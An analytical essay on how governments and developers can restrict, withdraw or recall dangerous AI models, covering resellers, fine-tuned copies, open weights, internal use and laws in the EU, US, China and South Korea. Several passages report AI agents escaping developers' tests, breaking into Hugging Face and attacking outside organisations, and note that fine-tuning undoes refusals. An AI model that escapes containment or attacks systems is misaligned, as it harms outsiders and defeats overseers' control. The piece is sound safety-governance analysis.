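AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI's cancellation, Google announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, but withheld it from the public for the time being. According to Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a very small group of testers got it first, with a focus on cyber defence. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would follow once the company was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Argon could therefore accurately be called either withheld, because most people could not use it, or restricted, because a few could.

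The restriction lasted 13 days. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Other restrictions have been less clearly temporary. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July for governments and trusted partners only, with no date for a general release, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

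Even a two-week head start is useful in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services early access to advanced models so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A defender who fixes a flaw during those two weeks removes that target permanently. Few such repairs exist in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a server. The biology company could restrict its model to vetted hospitals, but it would probably have to keep the restriction for years.

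### Following the copies

So far, the biology company has kept control of its model's weights. Suppose it had sold the model as widely as OpenAI sells its models. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its developer interface and Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The maker of Devin, a coding agent, built GPT-6 Astra into its product on launch day.

A cloud reseller may pass each request to the developer's servers, in which case the developer can cut off every customer at once. Or it may run its own copy of the model, in which case the developer can cut customers off only if the reseller cooperates. The developer would want a contract that requires the reseller to switch the model off within hours (withdrawal), and a separate promise to delete its copies, including backups (recall), because a reseller could switch the model off and forget to delete it.

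Products built on the model stop getting answers as soon as the company refuses their requests. Those products' customers may never have heard of the company. A hospital could discover that its records software depended on the biology model only when the software stopped working, or when the supplier quietly switched to another model that made different mistakes. Answers already stored in the products would remain.

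Versions that customers have fine-tuned need more care. A common technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If part of the network is a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, W, the fine-tuned version uses

W + BA

where B is a grid of 8,192 by 16 numbers and A is one of 16 by 8,192. The add-on contains 262,144 numbers, compared with about 67 million in W, and is useless without W. Deleting every copy of W therefore disables every version made this way. But if the company retrained all the weights for a customer, the result is a complete second model that keeps working until somebody switches it off too.

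These fine-tuned versions should be among the first withdrawn, because even innocent fine-tuning can undo refusals or restore a skill that unlearning had removed. A company can avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning. GPT-6.2 doesn't support it, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese review of the model.

Nothing the company does to its own service affects a thief who has the weights. Even a leak from a small, approved group can be impossible to reverse. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights continued to circulate.

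Withdrawal also can't reach a rival's model that has already trained on the company's answers, though it does stop the rival from collecting more. The company may itself have trained smaller, cheaper models on the withdrawn model's outputs, as developers often do, and it would have to test each of them for the dangerous skill.

The table assumes that the company hosts the model and that one reseller runs its own copy.

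| Copy | Restriction | Suspension or withdrawal | Recall | Destroying the company's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own service | Reached | Reached | Nothing to recall | Reached |
| The reseller's copy | If the reseller applies it | If the reseller switches it off | If the reseller deletes it | Not reached |
| Products that send requests to the company | Reached | Reached | Nothing to recall | Reached |
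| Fine-tuned versions on the company's servers | If the company includes them | If the company includes them | Nothing to recall | Add-ons stop working, but full copies need deleting too |
| Stolen weights | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| A rival's model trained on the outputs | Not reached | Not reached, but it gets no new answers | Not reached | Not reached |

Withholding the model would have prevented nearly all of these copies, though someone could still steal an unreleased model. After release, the company needs a list of everything that runs on the weights or is derived from them. Product names are a poor guide to what belongs on that list. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so withdrawing only Fable 5 would have left the same capabilities available in Mythos 5.

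### Why nobody can recall open weights

Released model weights are harder to recall than cars. A carmaker often has a record of the owner, who usually wants the repair, and nobody can drive the car while it is in the workshop. But people can download a weights file anonymously, copy it perfectly in minutes and run it on a computer with no internet connection. Someone who wants the dangerous capability has no reason to give the file up, and can keep a second copy after handing over the first.

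Recalling most of the copies would achieve little. If 100,000 people had downloaded the biology model and 99.9 per cent of them deleted it, 100 copies would remain, and any one of those 100 people could post the file again. The developer also cannot rely on an expiry date or a remote off switch, because these are part of the software that runs the model, and anyone who has the weights can run them with other software.

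Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway released in October 2022, shows what happens when a developer tries to withdraw an open-weight model. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. Thiel thought these images had probably influenced models trained on them. But such models could also produce abusive images by combining what they had learned about children and about adult pornography.

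LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled the list, took it offline, but this didn't change the models already trained on it. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing, wherever feasible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, Runway's copy disappeared from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

After the removal, programs that fetched the model automatically from Runway's page stopped working until someone gave them another address, and new users could no longer get the model from Runway. This probably put off some casual users. But other people soon posted identical copies, including on Hugging Face itself. Existing downloads still worked, and so did the many fine-tuned versions that hobbyists had made and shared.

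Stable Diffusion 2.0, a replacement released in November 2022, was trained on data filtered for sexual content, but many users disliked the results and kept using the older model. By the definitions used here, Runway withdrew its copy of the older model, but the model itself was never recalled.

### When the developer keeps using the model

After a public withdrawal, the developer's own staff can normally keep using the model, and they may have strong reasons to, since it can write code, run experiments and produce training data for its successor. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A developer that keeps these benefits for itself loses much less from a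 withdrawal than its customers do.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are now arguing about whether to make this arrangement permanent for their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One proposal is to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Outsiders might then get some of the benefit through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Other insiders think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

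Keeping a model internal keeps it from the people the biology company fears most, members of the public who want to make a pathogen. A few hundred employees are much easier to vet and monitor than millions of customers. But an employee might still misuse the model, and someone might steal the weights.

If the fault is in the model's propensities, internal use may even be the riskiest kind. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do more damage with access to the developer's own code and computers than in a customer's spreadsheet. An internal model has also already harmed outsiders. Mills attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

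An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers how its own staff use its models. Anthropic earns its money by releasing models, so it has an interest in playing down the benefits of withholding them, but the Hugging Face hack supports the remark. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, took a similar view when explaining the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

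What that requires depends on the fault. The biology company could let its staff use the withdrawn model for ordinary office work with the classifiers still on, and allow only a few researchers to use it without them. OpenAI would have needed different controls for GPT-6.1 Astra, such as limits on what the model could access and a check on its actions that didn't rely on its own reports. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used GPT-6.2 internally under controls similar to those for customers, but doubts that OpenAI's monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

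Internal use also makes new dangers harder for outsiders to find. The outside biologists could test the company's model only because it was on sale. Once the company withdraws it, only its own staff and the evaluators it lets in can look for further dangers. Several of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and a company under that pressure could keep using a withdrawn model for years without telling anyone what else it had found.

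## Which laws allow a government to order withdrawal

If the biology company refuses to withdraw its model, a government needs a law that allows it to order the withdrawal. The United States has no law written for this purpose, and in June 2026 its government used export controls against Anthropic. The European Union has the AI Act, passed in 2024, which allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. Other governments mostly have powers over data, online content or business conduct, which they might stretch to cover a dangerous capability.

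### The steps under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the leading models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU, for example by harming public health, and be able to spread widely. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

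Suppose the outside biologists send their findings to Brussels. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but the panel doesn't have to prove that the danger is real. The AI Office then decides whether to act, and it can also act without an alert.

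The Commission would probably begin by requesting information under Article 91, which lets it require the company to hand over its technical documentation and anything else needed to check whether the company is obeying the Act. The company's safety tests would show whether it had looked for the dangerous skill before release.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, or to have independent experts do it. It may do so to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge whether the company is complying when the documents aren't enough. The detailed rules are in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on July 20, 2026. The Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators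 do.

With the weights, evaluators could seriously test whether a capability had been removed. They could run the fine-tuning attacks that showed most unlearning methods only suppress capabilities, and the company couldn't prepare for attacks it hadn't seen. But the AI Office may not have enough people to run these tests. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

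If the evaluation confirms the biologists' findings, the Commission can act under Article 93. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. The company might offer to send nearly all questions about pathogens to an older model. The Commission could accept this safeguard, make the promise legally binding and close the case, even though the capability would remain in the weights. Under the July regulation, it can reopen the proceedings if the measures do not work or the company breaks its promise.

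If the company offers nothing adequate, the Commission can request measures. Article 93 lists these under three points:

| Point | What the Commission may request | Condition attached to this point |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
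| (c) | Restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

### What the Commission would have to show

All three points apply only "where necessary and appropriate", and only point (b), on mitigation, has a further condition. On a literal reading, the Commission can therefore ask for the whole model to be withdrawn without an evaluation or a serious concern, though it needs both to ask for a mitigation such as a new classifier.

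The EU's legislators probably did not want the harshest measure to need the least evidence. They may have seen withdrawal as a way to deal with companies that disobey. Recital 164, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, presents all these measures as ways to enforce companies' obligations. A company that refused for a year to hand over any documents might then lose access to the market even though nobody had been able to evaluate its model. If withdrawal required an evaluation, such a company could avoid withdrawal by obstructing the evaluation.

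This reading also creates a difficulty, because a company could obey every rule and still have a model whose dangers appear only after release. However, Article 55 of the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that learned of such a danger and left it in place would probably be breaking the law from then on. Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, so points (b) and (c) are the natural way to enforce it.

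The words "necessary and appropriate" probably limit the Commission more than they seem to. EU authorities have to act proportionately, which means choosing the least burdensome measure that will achieve the aim. The biology company's lawyers would ask why a better classifier wasn't enough. The Commission would have a strong answer if it had evidence that unlearning had failed and that attackers kept getting past the safeguards. The Act doesn't formally require remediation to have failed first, but a withdrawal order without such evidence would be much easier to overturn.

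The definition of systemic risk could also become a problem as a model ages, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If competitors overtake the biology company, it could argue that its model no longer poses a systemic risk, even though the model would still be just as useful to someone making a pathogen. Point (c) doesn't contain the term, so the Commission may find it easier to use in such a case.

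The Act also does not apply until August 2, 2027 to models that went on the market before August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

### What it means to withdraw a model

Article 93 allows the Commission to request the withdrawal or recall of a model, but Article 3 defines both words only for AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a chat window. The amended version of Article 3 leaves the definitions of withdrawal and recall unchanged.

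Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from the businesses and public bodies using it, take it out of service or disable it. If a court applied these definitions to models by analogy, cutting off a hospital that already used the biology model might count as a recall, though most people would call it a withdrawal. The Commission would be wise to request both and specify which copies it means.

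The analogy works oddly for open-weight models, because a recall only has to aim at getting copies back or disabling them. A company that had published its weights could delete its download page, ask other websites to do the same, and tell users to stop using the model. It could then say it had carried out the recall, even though thousands of copies were still running.

An order would also cover only the EU market. Customers elsewhere could keep using the model, and someone in the EU might access it through a foreign account. The company's own staff could probably keep using it too, since Article 93 is about supply.

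The Commission may be able to avoid the problem of definitions by acting against AI systems instead of models. Under the Act, national authorities can already make companies withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. Christoph explains that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, puts the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model. The Commission could therefore act against the biology company's chat service as a system, but it would still need Article 93 to act against copies of the model in other companies' products.

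### Urgent orders, fines and appeals

The procedure described so far could take months. In an emergency, the July regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding (one based on a first examination of the evidence) that the company has broken the Act.

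The power looks well suited to a case involving a pathogen, but a company might challenge it. The Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. The Commission created them in a regulation meant to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines. EU law doesn't allow the Commission to give itself important new powers in this way, so a court would have to decide whether an emergency ban counts as a detailed arrangement. The Act also doesn't expressly list disobeying an interim order as a finable offence, although the Commission could still fine the company for the underlying breach.

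The Commission enforces the Act mainly through fines, since it can't switch off a company's servers. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act, ignoring a requested measure, giving misleading information and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for the last two, but Article 101 doesn't include that figure.

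If the biology company earned €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion from the EU, the maximum fine for refusing to withdraw would be €300 million, less than two months of its European revenue. A company that thought only about money might pay the fine and keep selling, but it would risk further fines for continued refusal, and most large customers wouldn't want to buy a product the Commission had told it to withdraw.

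Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. For other measures, Article 94 gives companies the rights that EU product-safety law gives to manufacturers. Companies normally have at least ten working days to comment, unless the matter is too urgent. A company can then challenge any decision under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

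### What the Code of Practice adds

Many companies have also promised to withdraw models without waiting for an order. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups for its safety chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta is the best-known company that hasn't.

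Each signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, with a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, supplying or using a model only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risk again before proceeding.

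The Code goes further than Article 93 in one respect, because it covers a company's own use of the model as well as supply to customers. A signatory that withdrew a model because of an unacceptable risk couldn't simply keep using it internally.

The weakness is that the company sets the level of acceptable risk and judges whether its own model exceeds it. The biology company could decide that its classifiers kept the risk acceptable and leave the model on sale. If the AI Office disagreed, it would have to use its legal powers. The Code also lets a company show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Breaking a promise in the Code therefore isn't automatically an offence, but doing so would make it harder for the company to claim that it was managing the risk properly.

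### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has held these powers since August 2, 2026, and so far has mainly used the mildest of them. It sent its first formal demands for information in late August. They went to more than 30 companies, most of which had not been in informal contact with the AI Office, according to the German article *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

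By then several AI agents had escaped from their developers' tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations. On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do about such incidents, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised a possible recall in connection with particular incidents.

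Regnier's phrase "extreme cases" suggests that the Commission doesn't see point (c) as an easy option. But the phrase comes from an answer at a press briefing, which doesn't bind the Commission or a court.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

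On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in its analysis of models used inside companies, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The agents escaped during tests, so if the tested models weren't yet on sale, OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents.

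The article's exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't help the Commission, even when an agent attacks a real company. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

A better argument is that the Act does require a company that sells powerful models to assess and reduce their systemic risks, and the incidents are evidence of how well it has done so. A company that can't contain an agent in its own test may have assessed those risks badly, and the same weakness may affect the models it sells. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. This seems reasonable for a model closely related to one already on the market, and less so for an experiment unrelated to any product.

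The dispute matters less for the biology company, because its model was already on sale when the outside biologists tested it. It would matter a great deal if the company had found the same skill before release and kept the model for its staff. Apollo Research argues that using a model inside a company can bring it under the Act, but acknowledges this is uncertain for general-purpose models.

### Erasing a model under data-protection law

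An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can also lead to the destruction of a model. Under the GDPR, each country has an authority that can stop an organisation from using people's personal data unlawfully. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

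Ireland's authority later asked what should happen to a model that a company has trained on unlawfully processed data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, answered in Opinion 28/2024 that an authority can impose a fine, temporarily limit the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

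The order must be proportionate, and in judging this the authority may consider how the company could fix the problem, such as by retraining the model. The Board therefore treats erasure as an option when milder remedies don't work.

The opinion also gives successful removal a legal effect. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, even if the company trained it unlawfully. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. This test resembles the cost definition of removal, since what someone is reasonably likely to do depends on the time and money it takes. A model would presumably not qualify if someone could extract the data after ten minutes of fine-tuning.

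None of this helps much against a dangerous capability, because the methods for enhancing a virus aren't personal data. If the biology company had trained its model on patients' records unlawfully, an authority might order it to erase the model, but the company could then train a new one on all the same virology without the records.

### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has been ordering companies to delete models for years. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, which ran an app for storing photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum agreed to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms it had developed with them.

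In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that their weight-loss app for children as young as eight had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it.

In both cases, the reasoning is that a company shouldn't profit from data it had no right to use. If it could keep the model after deleting the data, it would still benefit from breaking the rules. That is fair, but it means an order depends on how the company got its training data, not on what the model can do. Everalbum would have had to delete its face-recognition models even if they were harmless. The biology company's model couldn't be withdrawn on these grounds, however dangerous it was, because it was trained on published papers.

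The remedy is also poorly suited to removing dangerous capabilities. Everalbum could have complied by training a new model on photographs it was allowed to use, but a biology model retrained without particular papers could still have the dangerous skill.

The FTC has a broader power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In 2023, the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms built on them.

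The Rite Aid case is a closer precedent because the harm came from what the system did. But the victims were Rite Aid's own customers, and the mistakes had already happened. With the biology model, the FTC would have to persuade a court that selling it was likely to injure consumers, even though the worst harm would come from a criminal customer and fall on people who might never have heard of the company. The FTC would also have to show that the injury outweighed the benefits to the hospitals and drug companies that used the model.

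Deception may be easier to prove. Suppose the biology company advertised that it had removed its model's dangerous knowledge, and an outside team then recovered that knowledge. The FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. But the obvious remedy would be to correct the claim, which the company could do by admitting that its model was still dangerous.

All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC can order a company to delete a model without its consent. A company can challenge an FTC order in a federal appeals court, but it normally gives up that right by settling.

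### The executive order, state laws and federal bills

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026, ten days before the government's action against Anthropic. An executive order can direct how federal agencies use the powers Congress has given them, but it can't by itself create a power to take a private company's product off the market. The government based its action against Anthropic on export-control law.

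California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models, but neither law lets the state order a model's withdrawal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

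In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. The governor vetoed it. Under the law that replaced it, the attorney general could fine a developer for failing to withdraw a dangerous model as its published plan promised, but developers can reduce that risk by promising less.

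New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition might have supported a withdrawal, since a developer that learned of such a risk could hardly keep offering the model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

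Some federal bills go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill would keep out a company that refused testing, but would be less useful against one that cooperated and whose model then turned out to be dangerous.

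### China and South Korea

Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If a user is doing something illegal with the service, the provider must warn the user, restrict some functions, or suspend or end the user's access.

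The stricter draft of April 2023 gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it wouldn't produce the content again. The final version has no such deadline. Attackers have easily reversed most unlearning, so a strict duty to keep the content from ever reappearing would have been nearly impossible to meet.

When a provider breaks the rules, Article 21 requires the authorities to first apply China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, some of which allow them to close a business. Where those laws don't provide a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 20 allows China's internet regulator to have foreign services blocked.

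The rules mostly govern what a model produces. Instructions for making a pathogen would almost certainly be illegal content, so the authorities could act against the biology company if its model gave them out. If the company's classifiers blocked every such answer, the capability in the weights wouldn't obviously break any of these articles. The rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can keep a model for its own research. A suspension wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded.

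South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose systems used more than a set amount of computing in training to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. If the Minister of Science and ICT suspects a violation, Article 40 allows officials to investigate. The minister can then order whatever is necessary to stop or correct the violation.

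The order is aimed at the violation, so it is unclear whether it could require withdrawal. If the biology company had done nothing about the risk, the minister might argue that only stopping the service would end the violation. If the company had added reasonable safeguards that sometimes failed, it could reply that it was already reducing the risk, as the law requires. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer might obey for other reasons, but not because of the fine.

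South Korea has also ordered the destruction of a model, for a reason similar to the FTC's. In January 2025, its privacy regulator told the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a customer-scoring model because Alipay had built it with data from Kakao Pay users who hadn't consented.

### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Must an earlier fix have failed? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
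| EU, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Not expressly, but it helps to show that withdrawal is proportionate | EU courts |
| EU, interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | European Commission | No | EU courts |
| EU, erasure under the GDPR | Unlawful use of personal data | National data-protection authority | Not strictly, but the authority considers milder remedies | National courts |
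| US, model deletion | An unfair or deceptive practice, or unlawful collection of children's data | FTC or a federal court | No | Federal appeals court, unless the company settles |
| China, suspension of a service | A breach of the rules on generative AI | Internet regulator and other authorities | Yes, unless the circumstances are serious | Administrative review, then the courts |
| South Korea, order to stop or correct | A breach of the AI Basic Act | Minister of Science and ICT | No | Administrative appeal or the courts |

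China's rules come closest to allowing withdrawal only after a fix has failed, because the authorities normally suspend a service only if the provider has refused to correct it. But a provider that sincerely tries to correct its service and fails has not refused to do so. The biology company would most likely be in this position, since it might apply the best available unlearning method and find that outside testers could still recover the skill. The Chinese authorities would then have to base a suspension on the seriousness of the circumstances.

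The Commission is better placed to deal with a developer that sincerely tried to remove a capability and failed, because it can demand the weights, test the edit itself and ask for withdrawal based on the results. No other authority in the table has a comparable right to test a general-purpose model. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but its model-deletion cases depended on how companies had behaved, and it has no laboratory to test whether a model can help someone make a virus.

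An appeal may be decided too late to be of much use, because in most of these systems an order stays in force during the appeal unless a judge suspends it. To have an order suspended in the EU, the company would have to show that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, and judges there rarely count lost revenue as irreparable. The suspension of Fable 5 ended before any court could rule on it.

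Unlike the company, the hospitals that depend on its model have almost no right to be heard. A customer can challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else only if the decision concerns that customer directly and individually, and a hospital that is one of thousands of users would struggle to meet that test. The Commission could decide that withdrawing the model was proportionate without having to ask any hospital what it would use instead.

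## When withdrawal should be required

The laws just described mostly let officials decide for themselves when a dangerous model must be withdrawn. The EU's test, "necessary and appropriate", could justify almost any decision. A government that wants to use such a power fairly needs a more precise test, preferably one it publishes before it has a particular company in mind.

The argument for making the biology company withdraw its model has six premises:

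1. The model can help someone do serious harm.
2. The company has had a fair amount of time to remove the capability and hasn't managed it.
3. The company's safeguards leave too much risk.
4. Withdrawing the model would reduce that risk.
5. Users would lose less than the public would gain.
6. A competent body can establish all of this.

If all six premises are true, somebody should be able to order the withdrawal. The second premise matters only because of the third, since a company whose safeguards work well enough doesn't have to remove anything.

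### Proof of danger, and time to deal with it

The company could dispute the first premise by pointing out that nobody has made a pathogen with its model. The outside biologists showed that the model could guide a person with modest training through some of the work, but an attacker would also need materials, equipment and a lot of luck. Most product regulators act on injuries, and none have occurred here.

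Waiting for injuries makes sense when each one is small and the regulator can learn from the first few, but with a pathogen the first injury might be an outbreak. The company is still right to ask for more than a high score on a quiz. A regulator could ask two groups of novices to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, one group with the model and the other with only the internet and other available models. The difference between their success rates would be much better evidence of what the model adds.

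Some American proposals would not let the government act on such evidence. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The model must have escaped its developer's control, interfered with a shutdown, hidden something from a monitoring system, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of damage. These conditions suit a runaway agent, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. They don't suit the biology model, which does exactly what its users ask, because the department would have to wait for deaths before it could order a shutdown.

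The second premise depends on what counts as a fair amount of time. An unlearning edit takes hours and retraining takes at least three months, by the estimates given earlier. If the regulator allows two weeks, the company can only try an edit, which outside testers will probably reverse. Allowing six months may give the company time to retrain, but it leaves the public exposed to the risk throughout that period.

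The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced this choice with the Boeing 737 MAX. After one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, or roughly one every three years. Boeing expected to have new software much sooner than that, so the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

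Even if crashes average one every three years, the first could come at any time. A better arrangement would set several deadlines. The biology company might have two days to block nearly all questions about pathogens, a month to try an edit and have outsiders attack it, and six months to retrain. If the company missed the first deadline, the regulator could suspend the model at once. If it met the first but missed the others, the regulator would have to decide whether blocking was good enough to rely on indefinitely.

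### How much risk safeguards may leave

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so applying the third premise requires a way to tell tolerable failures from intolerable ones. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic began drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic has published an early version, which covers only cybersecurity. It grades each jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

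The grade comes from adding up scores on four questions:

| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do it | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it unlock? | One vulnerability | Many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work is it to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
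| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it? | A trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the grade is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum grade, which assessors can raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no fix it can apply soon, which is also when a government is most likely to consider a withdrawal.

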